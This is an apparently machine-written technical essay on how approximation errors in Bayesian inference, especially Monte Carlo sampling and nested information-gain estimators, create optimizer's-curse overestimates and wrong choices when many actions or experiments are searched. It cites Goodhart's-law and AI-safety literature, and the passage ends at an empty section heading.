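# Approximate Bayesian inference errors under strong optimization over actions

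## Why exact Bayesian updating avoids the optimizer's curse and approximate updating may not

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about the world, updates those probabilities when data arrive, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Nobody can do this exactly for most problems of any size, so people and computers use approximations, which contain errors. These errors may hardly matter when the agent chooses between two or three actions. But if it scores millions of actions and takes the one with the highest score, there is a fair chance that score is too high.

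In a small example, a clinic must choose between an old drug, worth 2 units of benefit, and a new drug, worth 10 if it works and −4 if it does not. The *prior* is the probability that the clinic gives each hypothesis before it sees data, which is 1/4 that the new drug works and 3/4 that it does not. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. A patient who tests the new drug recovers with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it does not. In this case, the patient recovers. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood, which gives 0.225 for both hypotheses, and rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the probability distribution over hypotheses after the data, which gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. The *posterior mean* of an action a, written μ(a), is the exact expected value of a under the exact posterior. It is 3 for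 the new drug and 2 for the old one. The new drug's expected value was −0.5 before the test, so this one recovery changes the better choice from the old drug to the new one.

### Goodhart failure and the optimizer's curse

A Goodhart failure happens when an agent optimizes a proxy for value so hard that the proxy stops tracking value. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple example. Value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, resources limit the two by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the optimizer can measure only happiness. It starts at x = y = 3 and then puts everything into x. Measured happiness rises steadily to about 4.25, but beauty falls to 0, so total value drops from 6 to about 4.25.

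That proxy left out beauty entirely, but a proxy can also fail when it leaves nothing out and is merely noisy. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent smaller than the world it reasons about, lists noise as one of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law and calls it "regressional". (The other three are extremal, where optimization leaves the range in which proxy and value were correlated; causal, where the two were correlated but changing the proxy does not change the value; and adversarial, where another agent manipulates the proxy.) The regressional mechanism is better known as the *optimizer's curse*, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value has been overestimated.

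That name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University. Their simplest case has three options, each truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest of the three averages about 0.85, so an executive who picks that option and expects its estimated value will be disappointed by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The gap grows with the number of options. Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options.

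The general proof takes one line. Let V(a) be the true value of option a and X(a) its unbiased estimate, let k be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V(k) − X(k) ≤ V(k) − X(b) ≤ V(b) − X(b).

The left inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the right one holds because b has the highest value. Since b does not depend on the estimates, the expression on the far right averages zero, so the surprise V(k) − X(k) is zero or negative on average. The blog essay *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) presents this argument and adds that the average is strictly negative whenever the analyst has some chance of picking wrongly.

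### The result for exact posterior means

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as data. The analyst states a prior for the true values and a likelihood for the estimates given those values, then ranks the options by posterior mean. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each estimate adds noise of variance 1. The posterior mean is then half the estimate. Among three such options, the highest estimate averages about 1.20, while the true value of that option averages 0.60. Its posterior mean also averages 0.60, so the analyst is not disappointed on average.

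Halving every estimate does not change the ranking, but unequal noise can, because it shrinks estimates by different proportions. If two actions each have a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 3 with noise variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with noise variance 1 shrinks to 1, so the action with the lower estimate ranks higher.

None of this depends on normal distributions. Write D for the data, R for any random numbers that the agent's algorithm uses, and â for the action it picks. If â depends on D and R and on nothing else, then

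E[V(â) | D, R] = μ(â).

Once D and R are fixed, the algorithm's choice â is a particular action a. The random numbers R come from a generator unrelated to the value of any action, so given D they add no information about V(a). Therefore E[V(a) | D, R] = E[V(a) | D], which is μ(a) by definition.

The argument holds for any number of actions and any method of search. An agent that ranks a trillion actions by exact posterior mean has zero expected disappointment, as does one that ranks two. Smith and Winkler's raw estimates do lead to expected disappointment because they are unbiased *given the true values*, whereas the agent must choose knowing only the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that ranking by posterior mean yields at least as much true value on average as ranking by raw estimate, so correcting the forecasts doesn't make choices worse on average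 and may improve them.

The result holds on average over the agent's own uncertainty, so any single choice may still turn out badly. It also assumes that the expected values are finite and that D contains everything informative that influenced the choice. If the agent uses the outcome of a new experiment during the search, it must add that outcome to D and update on it before calculating μ.

A more demanding assumption is that the prior and the likelihood are right. The expectation in the formula uses the agent's probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose that an agent with an extremely flat prior meets Smith and Winkler's three worthless options. Its posterior means will almost equal the raw estimates, so it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, just as if it had taken those estimates at face value. This doesn't contradict the proof, because under such a prior it is very unlikely that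 three options would be so close in value. In most of the cases that the agent expects, the best option is so far ahead that noise would not hide it. This kind of error is called *model error*. It comes from a wrong prior, likelihood or set of hypotheses, and it would remain even if the calculation were exact.

Finally, the proof supposes that the agent ranks actions by μ(a) itself. Usually it has only an approximation.

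### When the agent can only estimate the posterior mean

Call the number that the agent actually computes m(a), the *estimated value*, and write

m(a) = μ(a) + e(a).

The *approximation error* e(a) is the computed number m(a) minus the exact posterior mean μ(a), assuming the prior and likelihood are correct. We count any random draws in the approximation as part of R. Every computed number is then fixed given D and R, so the proof above still applies and the chosen action is worth μ(â) on average. The agent expects m(â), so its average disappointment is m(â) − μ(â) = e(â), the error at the chosen action, which we call the *overestimate*.

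Let a∗ be the action with the highest exact posterior mean, and suppose that the agent picks the action with the highest m. Since m(â) ≥ m(a∗) and μ(a∗) ≥ μ(â), the error at the chosen action, e(â), is at least as high as e(a∗), the error at the action the agent should have chosen. If a sampling method is unbiased, so that e(a) averages zero over the draws at every fixed action, then e(a∗) averages zero and e(â) averages zero or more. This is the optimizer's curse with the exact posterior mean in place of the truth. Smith and Winkler's example also applies here. If three actions have posterior means of exactly zero, and the computing noise is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the highest score averages 0.85. Muehlhauser's essay can already be read this way, since he defines an option's "true" expected value as the one you would calculate with unlimited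 time, money and computation.

A deterministic approximation is in one respect worse placed. It has no random draws to average over, and nothing obliges its errors to cancel.

The *decision loss* is the amount of exact expected value that the agent gives up by choosing â instead of a∗. Neth defines an analogous quantity, "ideal proxy loss", for an optimizer with the wrong utility function. Substituting μ = m − e gives

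μ(a∗) − μ(â) = [m(a∗) − m(â)] + e(â) − e(a∗) ≤ e(â) − e(a∗),

because the bracket is zero or negative. If no error anywhere exceeds ε in size, the loss is at most 2ε. It can come arbitrarily close to that, when the approximation flatters a poor action by ε and marks the best one down by ε.

So an agent can search as hard as it likes if its estimates are accurate to within ε at *every* action, but accuracy on average doesn't give this protection. If the estimates for a million actions are all exact except one, which is 50 too high, the average error is only 0.00005. A thorough search will still choose the overestimated action if its true posterior mean is within 50 of the best.

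The size of an overestimate does not determine how much value is lost by choosing the wrong action. Suppose the clinic cannot compute its posterior and instead draws ten samples from it, each of which is "works" or "does not work" with probability 1/2. If seven are "works", the clinic estimates the new drug's value at 5.8 when the exact figure is 3. It overestimates by 2.8 but loses nothing, because the new drug is still the better choice. If only three are "works", the clinic estimates the new drug's value at 0.2 and chooses the old one, whose value of 2 it knows exactly. The overestimate is then zero and the loss is 1. Over all possible sets of ten draws, the overestimate averages 0.86 and the loss 0.38. An approximation that added 100 to the exact value of every action would produce an overestimate of 100 but no loss, because the ranking of the actions would not change.

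In Smith and Winkler's main example the loss is zero too, since all three options are worth the same. They also varied the separation between the true values, but a simulation error made the published figures wrong, and they issued a correction in 2007. In the corrected figures, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the executive picks the best option 73% of the time but is still disappointed by 0.54 on average (the original paper had 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

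An overestimate that doesn't make the choice worse can still do harm when somebody later uses the number. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes such a case in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). A planner faces many possible situations, picks the better-looking of two options in each, and then averages the estimates for the chosen options to value the plan as a whole. Each choice may be the best one given the information, but the average is still systematically too high, and a planner who uses it to decide how much to spend will spend too much.

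### How the question arose

Muehlhauser's essay presented Smith and Winkler's remedy to readers interested in AI safety and called it "rather straightforward". Demski once agreed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart failure, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), mainly for reasons involving wrong priors.

Demski first argues from intuition that if it is unsafe to optimize a somewhat wrong value function, then it should also be unsafe to optimize a weighted mixture of such functions, because the mixture is also somewhat wrong. The mixture may withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees this as a difference of degree. He then turns to the proof that a Bayesian agent cannot predict, from its own beliefs, that its estimates will be too high on average. An outside observer may still see them come out too high repeatedly. Ruling that out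 normally requires assuming *realizability*, meaning that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. Demski finds this assumption implausible for any agent that is a small part of the world it models.

Demski points out that if the correct value function has a posterior weight below one half, the action with the highest expected value may be the worst possible one by that function, as long as it scores well on enough of the others. A commenter objected that this worst case requires value to be roughly linear in resources. The commenter argued that if value collapses whenever some key ingredient runs out, even a modest weight on the correct function will deter the agent from using that ingredient up. Demski agreed that extra assumptions were necessary but was unsure about making this one.

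All of this is model error. A few months earlier, *Embedded Agency* had also briefly raised the problem of computation. It gave two reasons why "just use Bayes" is not enough: Bayesian estimators are "very often intractable", and they need realizability. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms small research groups around safety projects, took up both points in its *AISC team report* (2023). The report gives the difficulty of specifying priors as the first reason why Bayes cannot beat Goodhart in practice, and limited computation as the second.

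The team compares an agent's *estimated* belief with an *ideal* belief, one free of both bad priors and computational limits. Maximizing expected value under the ideal belief avoids Goodhart's law as far as the agent's knowledge permits. But the agent has only the estimated belief, so it maximizes a proxy for the ideal expectation, which recreates the problem Bayesian reasoning was meant to solve. The report calls this a "second-level Goodhart's law". The team hoped that this problem would be milder than the original, since the gap between the proxy and its target is smaller, and doubted that further layers of belief about the error would help.

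This framing puts two gaps into one. Let μ_w(a) be the posterior mean under a correct prior and likelihood. Then

m(a) − μ_w(a) = e(a) + [μ(a) − μ_w(a)],

where e(a) is the error of calculation and the bracket is the model error. More computing can shrink e(a) and does nothing for the bracket. In the team's toy simulation, proxy scores track true value for "safe" actions and say almost nothing about "unsafe" ones, and an agent with an estimated belief still suffers a Goodhart effect from the unsafe group. The team drew the conclusion that misspecified beliefs can bring Goodhart's law back, which is about the bracket. What strong search does to e(a) alone they left open.

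### Why exact inference is usually unavailable

Exact updating is difficult because the rescaling step in Bayes' rule requires a sum over every hypothesis. With n yes-or-no unknowns, the sum has 2ⁿ terms, and with continuous unknowns it becomes an integral that often has no closed form. The calculation is sometimes easier when the problem has special structure. For example, a *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend directly on only a few others, and exact inference is quick if the diagram is a tree.

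Computing exact probabilities in general Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that a method that did it in polynomial time in every case could be used to solve, also in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". Any such list can be turned into a network with a fair coin for each variable, a node for each clause, and further nodes that combine the clauses, so that the last node is true exactly when all the clauses hold. The probability that the last node is true equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so computing it solves 3-SAT. Guaranteeing an approximation to within a factor of two is also NP-hard, because even that would distinguish a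 probability of zero from any positive probability.

Researchers used to draw stronger conclusions from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT requires time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm both decides whether a formula has solutions and counts them. It would therefore also compute the probability in the network above. Lower bounds on inference that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support.

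The new algorithm helps little in practice so far. Apart from polynomial factors, its running time is 2 to the power of a constant times n·log log n/√(log n). For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still about 0.97n times the constant. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open and inference is still NP-hard.

Agents therefore use approximations, which err in different ways. A *Monte Carlo estimate* averages over random draws, and its error is noise that shrinks with more draws. *Variational inference* replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. If that family is too simple, some error remains however long the computer runs. *Amortized inference* trains a network to output approximate posteriors directly, and its error at a given action depends on how well training prepared the network for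 that action.

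## Choosing among many actions with a finite number of posterior samples

Monte Carlo estimation is the easiest of these approximations to analyse, because its error at any single action averages zero and has a predictable size. The agent draws N hypotheses h₁, …, h_N independently from the posterior, works out the value v(a, h) that action a would have under each one, and takes the average:

m(a) = [v(a, h₁) + … + v(a, h_N)] / N.

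If the value of action a varies from draw to draw with standard deviation σ, the average of N draws has a standard deviation of σ/√N around the exact posterior mean μ(a). The clinic's new drug is worth 10 or −4 with equal probability, so σ is 7, and the average of ten draws has a standard deviation of 2.2. Reducing that to 0.22 takes a thousand draws. Each additional digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many draws, as Shapiro (2003) points out in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*. The advantage of sampling is that the error depends only on σ and N, not on the number of hypotheses, which makes the exact sum so long.

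Sampling from a posterior is often hard, but suppose the agent can do it exactly, so that its only error comes from stopping after N samples.

### Unbiased at every action, biased at the chosen one

Monte Carlo optimization estimates each average in a family from random samples and picks the member with the best estimate. *Parametric Learning and Monte Carlo Optimization* (Wolpert and Rajnarayan, 2007) notes that the sample average is unbiased for any fixed member of the family, but the best sample average is a biased estimate of the best true value. This is the optimizer's curse again, with noise of size σ/√N.

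The variance of an estimate is enough to judge the error in a single average, but an agent that compares actions must also consider how the errors at different actions are correlated. Suppose two actions have posterior means 0.5 apart, and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. If the two errors are always equal, they cancel in the comparison and the agent never picks the worse action. If they are independent, it picks the worse action 36% of the time, and if they are always opposite, 40% of the time.

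Wolpert and Rajnarayan call the result a trade-off between bias, variance and covariance, and they extend it to choosing which actions to consider. Similar actions have strongly correlated errors, so an agent choosing among them will probably pick nearly the best one, but even the best may not be very good. A larger and more varied set is likely to contain something better, but also more poor actions that could look good by luck. They suggest that a single number, the set's "effective size", might capture both the number of actions and the correlations among their errors.

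In operations research, the same procedure is called *sample average approximation*. It replaces an expectation with an average over a fixed sample, then optimizes the average as if it were exact. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, identify its optimistic bias with Smith and Winkler's curse. In their example of a 40-dimensional portfolio chosen from 100 observations, the sample average made the portfolio look better than it was. Their samples are observed data, though, and an investor can't get more past returns. An agent that samples from its own posterior can make as many draws as it has time for, so the error here counts as one of calculation.

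### How the overestimate grows with the number of actions

Suppose there are K actions and the error at each is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s = σ/√N. Let M be the largest of the K errors. The error at the chosen action cannot exceed M, so an upper bound on the average of M also bounds the average overestimate.

For any positive number t, exp(tM) is one of the K terms exp(t·e(a)), and all the terms are positive, so it is no larger than their sum. Each term averages exp(t²s²/2), a standard fact about the normal distribution. Therefore

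E[exp(tM)] ≤ K·exp(t²s²/2).

Because the exponential function curves upward, exp(t·E[M]) is at most E[exp(tM)], by Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[M] ≤ (ln K)/t + t·s²/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/s, and there it equals s√(2 ln K). So

E[e(â)] ≤ σ√(2 ln K / N).

With σ = 1, the formula gives these figures:

| Number of actions K | Bound on the average overestimate with 100 draws | Draws that hold the bound at 0.1 |
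|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 2,800 |
| 10^100 | 2.1 | 46,000 |

There are 10^100 plans with a hundred steps and ten options at each step. No agent could list them all, but a search might still find the one with the highest score, and the bound covers that case because it doesn't depend on how the agent searches. An agent that goes from a million actions to 10^100 needs only about 17 times as many draws. If all errors were like this, sampling would work well even under strong optimization.

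The same formula bounds the average decision loss. The loss is at most e(â) − e(a∗), and e(a∗) averages to zero because a∗ does not depend on the draws, so the average loss is at most the average of e(â).

The derivation doesn't assume independence, but independence affects how close the bound is to the true value. With 100 independent draws for each action and equal posterior means, the average overestimate is about 0.32 for a thousand actions and 0.49 for a million, so the bound is only slightly too high. It is much too high when the actions differ in value. If the posterior means of a million actions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the average overestimate falls to about 0.05, because the top action's estimate is high mostly due to its high posterior mean.

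### What shared draws change

In sample average approximation, an agent scores every action on the same set of N draws. This saves it from taking a separate set for each action, which would mean a million sets for a million actions, and usually makes the comparison more accurate. Shapiro explains why for two actions: the variance of the difference between their estimates is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and shared draws often make the covariance large.

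For example, suppose the errors at all K actions are normal with the same variance, and every pair has a correlation of 0.99. Each error is then the sum of a common part, which shifts all the scores equally and so cannot affect the choice, and a part specific to each action, which has a tenth of the original standard deviation. Because the common part averages zero, the average overestimate is a tenth of what independent draws would produce, and the agent can match the accuracy of independent draws with a hundredth as many draws per action.

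The standard sample-size result for a finite set of options comes from Kleywegt, Shapiro and Homem-de-Mello (2002), in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*. In the form that Shapiro gives, the action with the highest sample average has a decision loss of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − α, if

N ≥ (3σ_d²/ε²)·ln(K/α).

Here σ_d² is the largest variance, across draws, of the difference in value between a best action and an action whose loss exceeds ε. The logarithm appears for much the same reason as before. The chance that a given poor action overtakes the best one falls exponentially with N, and the chance that any of K actions does so is at most K times as large. With σ_d = 1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the formula requires about 5,000 draws for a million actions and 70,000 for 10^100. Shapiro considers it too conservative for choosing N in practice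 and values it mainly for showing the logarithmic growth. When an action consists of n continuous quantities, a similar argument shows that the required number of draws grows in proportion to n, provided that value doesn't change too steeply from one action to the next.

The estimated profit of a chosen action can be too high even when the action is optimal, as a textbook stock-ordering problem shows. In an example from Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan's 2013 survey, *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization*, a seller buys stock at 5 a unit, sells it at 6, and gets back 1 for each unit left over. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The best order is anything from 2 to 3 units, with an expected profit of 1.50. In one run of simulated demands, the order that looked best had an estimated profit of 2.00 with 10 draws, 2.50 with 30, 1.67 with 90 and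 1.35 with 270. The estimate was 1.00 too high with 30 draws, but the chosen order was 2 or 3 units every time, so the seller lost no expected profit.

The survey also covers the average bias, which never increases as N grows. When several options tie for best, the bias typically shrinks like 1/√N, and when one option is strictly best, it shrinks faster. In a second version of the problem, demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 10. Over 1,000 repetitions with 270 draws each, the estimated profit averaged about 1.1, compared with an exact value of 1.07. The seller can order any quantity, so K is infinite and the bound in terms of K is useless. But orders of 2.2 and 2.3 units have nearly the same error on the same draws, so the effective number of options is small.

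Modern solvers can search very large sets in this way. *Assortment Optimization and the Sample Average Approximation* (Khalid and Sturt, 2025) studies which products a firm should offer when it has a sample of customers' preferences. One of its test problems has more than 3,000 products, slightly more than 300 sampled preference rankings, and room for five products, which makes at least 2 × 10^15 possible assortments. An early method took a week to find the best one, a later method took six minutes, and the paper's method takes about 18 seconds. Better algorithms, solvers and computers have made the search faster, but the sample is still the same 300 or so rankings. For that many assortments, the bound above is nearly half the standard deviation of the revenue from one customer. The actual overestimate is probably smaller, because many assortments overlap and share most of their error.

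### A thousand gambles

Evaluating every action on the same posterior samples helps when the actions do well and badly under the same hypotheses, but not when each action fails under a different hypothesis.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and 1,000 gambles. Gamble j pays 1 unless hypothesis j is true, in which case it pays −10,000. Each gamble's exact posterior mean payoff is 0.999 − 10, or about −9. A safe action pays 0.5 under every hypothesis, so an agent that calculated these means exactly would take it.

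Suppose the agent scores every action on the same 1,000 draws. The draws miss any particular hypothesis with probability 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368, so on average they miss about 368 of the thousand. If they miss hypothesis j, gamble j pays 1 on every draw, so its estimated value is exactly 1 and a search over all the actions will prefer it to the safe one. This happens for at least one gamble unless the draws hit each hypothesis exactly once, which has probability of about 4 × 10^−433. In practice the agent always takes a gamble, overestimates its value by 10, and gives up 9.5 of exact expected value. Fresh draws for each gamble would not help, since on average about 368 gambles would still have no draws that include their bad outcome.

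The agent also can't detect the error by computing a standard error from the spread of the draws. The true standard deviation of a gamble's payoff is about 316, but the sampled payoffs of a missed gamble are all 1, so their sample variance and standard error are zero. The worst estimates in the set therefore look as certain as the estimate for the safe action. The bound σ√(2 ln K / N) still exceeds the actual overestimate if the agent uses σ = 316, but if it estimates σ from the winning gamble's draws, both σ and the bound will be zero.

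With 10,000 draws, the expected number of missed hypotheses falls to 0.045, and the chance of missing any is a little under 4.5%. At this sample size, one hit is enough to rule out a gamble because it lowers the estimate to just below zero. But the average loss is still about 0.42, which cancels most of the 0.5 gained from the safe action. It takes about 11,500 draws to reduce the chance of a miss to 1%.

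The agent's chance of being fooled depends on the number of actions it considers as well as the number of draws. If the agent with 10,000 draws considered only one gamble and the safe action, that chance would be 0.0045%. Considering all thousand gambles raises it almost a thousandfold. More generally, N draws miss a hypothesis of probability p with probability (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). If K actions each have their own disaster of probability p, the agent needs about (1/p)·ln(K/α) draws to keep the chance of missing any of them below α. The required number of draws still grows only logarithmically with K, but the factor 1/p can be enormous.

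Kleywegt and Shapiro, in an earlier version of the 2002 paper, show that rare outcomes can make sampling pick the wrong option even when there are only three. In their example, restated with values instead of costs, a rare event has probability 1/(k + 1). Option A is worth 1 normally and −2k if the event happens. Option B is always worth 0. Option C is worth −2 normally and k if the event happens. A and C both have an expected value just above −1, so B is best. If the N draws miss the event, they miss A's rare loss, and A looks worth 1. If they include the event and N is at most k/2, C's rare gain makes it look better than B. The agent therefore always chooses wrongly until N exceeds k/2, and k can be arbitrarily large.

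One standard response to rare outcomes is importance sampling, which draws some hypotheses more often than their posterior probability warrants and gives them less weight in the average. To evaluate gamble j, the agent would draw hypothesis j far more often. But each of the thousand gambles requires extra draws of a different hypothesis, and one set of draws can't oversample them all. Wolpert and Rajnarayan point out more generally that the best sampling distribution for choosing among options is not directly related to the best one for estimating any single option.

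### Light and heavy tails

The logarithm in the bound depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Kleywegt and Shapiro assume that the average of exp(t·v) is finite for t close to zero, which rules out distributions of v where extreme values are too common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every positive t. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

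Suppose that the value of every action exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for all x above 1, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.87. With 100 independent draws for each action, the normal formula would put the average overestimate below 0.46 for a million actions and below 0.56 for a billion. But a million actions involve 10^8 draws. The largest is typically around 500, which alone adds about 5 to its action's sample mean. For a billion actions, the largest draw is around 5,000 and adds about 50. The overestimate therefore grows with the cube root of K.

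These actions are all equally good, so choosing among them loses nothing. When actions differ in value, the tails also determine whether a stronger search finds better ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. In one part of the paper, they model optimization as keeping only the options whose score exceeds a threshold, and calculate the average true value of those options as the threshold rises. Their result applies here with μ(a) as the true value and e(a) as the error.

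If the tail of the error falls faster than every exponential, as a normal tail does, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the surviving options rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of value is sufficiently lighter, the average value eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random. The proof of the second result needs a condition slightly stronger than heavy tails. For example, suppose value is standard normal and the error exceeds 10 with probability 1/1,000. Value alone exceeds 10 with probability of about 10^−23, so almost every option that scores above 10 does so because of its error. With normal errors of variance s², by contrast, value makes up 1/(1 + s²) of a high score on average, however high the score is.

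The *AISC team report*, from AI Safety Camp, plots the same effect for a range of distributions. Value and error both follow generalized normal distributions, whose shape parameter β is 2 for the normal distribution and smaller for heavier tails. In the plots, an action's expected value given its score keeps rising with the score except where the error has β of 1 or less and a heavier tail than the value.

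Another of the team's examples is closer to what happens with a fixed number of draws. Each action has a normal error whose standard deviation is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3. Expected value then peaks at a score not far above zero and declines toward the prior mean as the score rises. Each error is light-tailed by itself, but pooled over all the actions, the errors have a tail that falls roughly like exp(−1.5·(0.3x)^(2/3)), which is slower than any exponential. An agent that gives every action the same number of draws can get errors of this kind, since some actions have far more variable payoffs than others. If it then ranks actions by score alone and ignores which scores are noisy, the actions it ranks highest may be little better than the prior mean.

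Under the independence assumption, selection never does worse on average than a random pick, but it can when the assumption fails. In a simulation in the blog post *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse*, a trader wants the best time in a month to sell a stock. She gets profit estimates for randomly chosen times and sells at the time with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, with normal noise that is larger for later times. With exact estimates, checking more candidate times always raises her average profit. With noisy ones, checking more eventually lowers it, until she does worse than by selling at a random time. This happens because she too often picks late times on the basis of noisy estimates, and those times are worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing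 a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which of the two applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

Whether errors are heavy-tailed in practice is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score a language model's outputs. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal. Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores and found nothing extreme. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they measured scores and not errors. They also think error and value are probably not independent in real reward models.

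Fixed limits on an agent's payoffs don't necessarily make it safe. No bounded distribution is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but Kwa and colleagues remark that one can still behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters. The thousand gambles have payoffs between −10,000 and 1. For averages of bounded payoffs, a version of the K-and-N bound holds with half the range in place of σ, but getting that bound down to 0.1 would take about 3.5 × 10^10 draws. With a thousand draws, the search picks a gamble with an exact posterior mean of −9, and a gamble picked at random would have done just as well.

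## Choosing experiments by their estimated information gain

The sampling errors above average to zero at any fixed action, so they matter only when a search favors actions whose estimates are too high by chance. In Bayesian experimental design, where the actions are experiments, the usual estimate of information gain is too high on average even for a single experiment. An experimenter who is uncertain about some quantity θ wants the experiment that will teach the most about it. An experiment's value depends only on the experimenter's prior and likelihood. If researchers simulate the outcomes from that same prior and likelihood, the model is correct by construction, and any mistake in the choice comes from the calculation.

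### An average inside a logarithm inside an average

Experimenters usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is −Σ p ln p over the hypotheses, in units called nats. The *expected information gain* of a design d, EIG(d), is the average amount by which the outcome y reduces the entropy of θ. In the clinic's test of the new drug, the prior probability of 1/4 has an entropy of 0.56. If the patient recovers, the posterior probability is 1/2 and the entropy rises to 0.69. If the patient doesn't recover, the probability drops to 0.045 and the entropy to 0.18. Recovery has probability 0.45, so the entropy after the test averages 0.41 and the expected information gain is 0.15 nats.

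Bayes' rule gives an equivalent formula:

EIG(d) = E[ln p(y|θ, d) − ln p(y|d)],

where the average is over values of θ from the prior and outcomes y from the likelihood. The first term is often easy, because it is just the likelihood. The second contains p(y|d), the overall probability of the outcome, which is the same sum over every hypothesis that makes exact updating difficult. The *nested Monte Carlo* estimator replaces it with a second round of sampling:

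1. Draw a θ from the prior and simulate an outcome y from it.
2. Draw M fresh hypotheses from the prior and average the probabilities they give to y.
3. Subtract the logarithm of that inner average from ln p(y|θ, d).
4. Repeat N times and average the results.

*BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark for automated experimental design, still scores designs with this estimator because it is simple and converges to the true value as N and M grow.

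### Why the estimate is too high, and more so for some designs

The inner average is an unbiased estimate of p(y|d), but its logarithm underestimates ln p(y|d) on average. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the inner average is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The two logarithms average −0.78, while ln 0.5 is −0.69. Because the logarithm curves downward, an estimate that is 0.2 too low reduces it more than an estimate that is 0.2 too high increases it. The estimator subtracts this logarithm, so the estimated information gain is 0.09 too high on average.

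For the general case, write the inner average as p + δ, where p is short for p(y|d). When δ is small,

ln(p + δ) ≈ ln p + δ/p − δ²/(2p²).

The error δ averages zero, and δ² averages σ²/M, where σ² is the variance of the likelihood of y across draws from the prior. Therefore

E[m(d)] − EIG(d) ≈ (1/2M)·E[σ²/p²],

where the average on the right is over outcomes y. In their survey of the field, Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, write this bias as C₁(d)/M and note that C₁ is always positive. N does not appear in it, so extra outer draws only make the estimate settle more firmly on the wrong number. An experimenter who wants ten times the accuracy must increase both N and M, which takes about a thousand times as much computing. Ordinary Monte Carlo needs a hundred times as much.

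The bias depends on the design through σ²/p². By Bayes' rule, the likelihood of a hypothesis divided by p(y|d) equals its posterior probability divided by its prior probability, and σ²/p² is the variance of that ratio across the prior. If an outcome barely changes the experimenter's beliefs, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and the bias is tiny. The bias is large when the outcome concentrates the posterior on a few hypotheses, because draws from the prior will rarely include them.

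This can reverse a ranking. Suppose θ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Experiment A asks whether θ is above 500 and gets the right answer 99% of the time. Experiment B uses an instrument that displays θ itself 15% of the time and otherwise displays a random number from 1 to 1,000. With an unlimited number of outer draws, the nested estimates, in nats, are:

| Inner draws M | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
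|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.696 | 0.752 |
| 100 | 0.642 | 0.682 |
| 1,000 | 0.638 | 0.629 |
| Exact value | 0.637 | 0.619 |

With 10 or 100 inner draws, the experimenter always picks B, the worse experiment. In about 90% of cases, none of the hundred inner draws equals the number on the display. The inner average then leaves out the one hypothesis that makes the display likely, so the estimate of p(y|d) is too low and the estimated information gain is too high. Choosing B loses only 0.018 nats, but no number of outer draws would remove this loss.

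### The four-dimensional test

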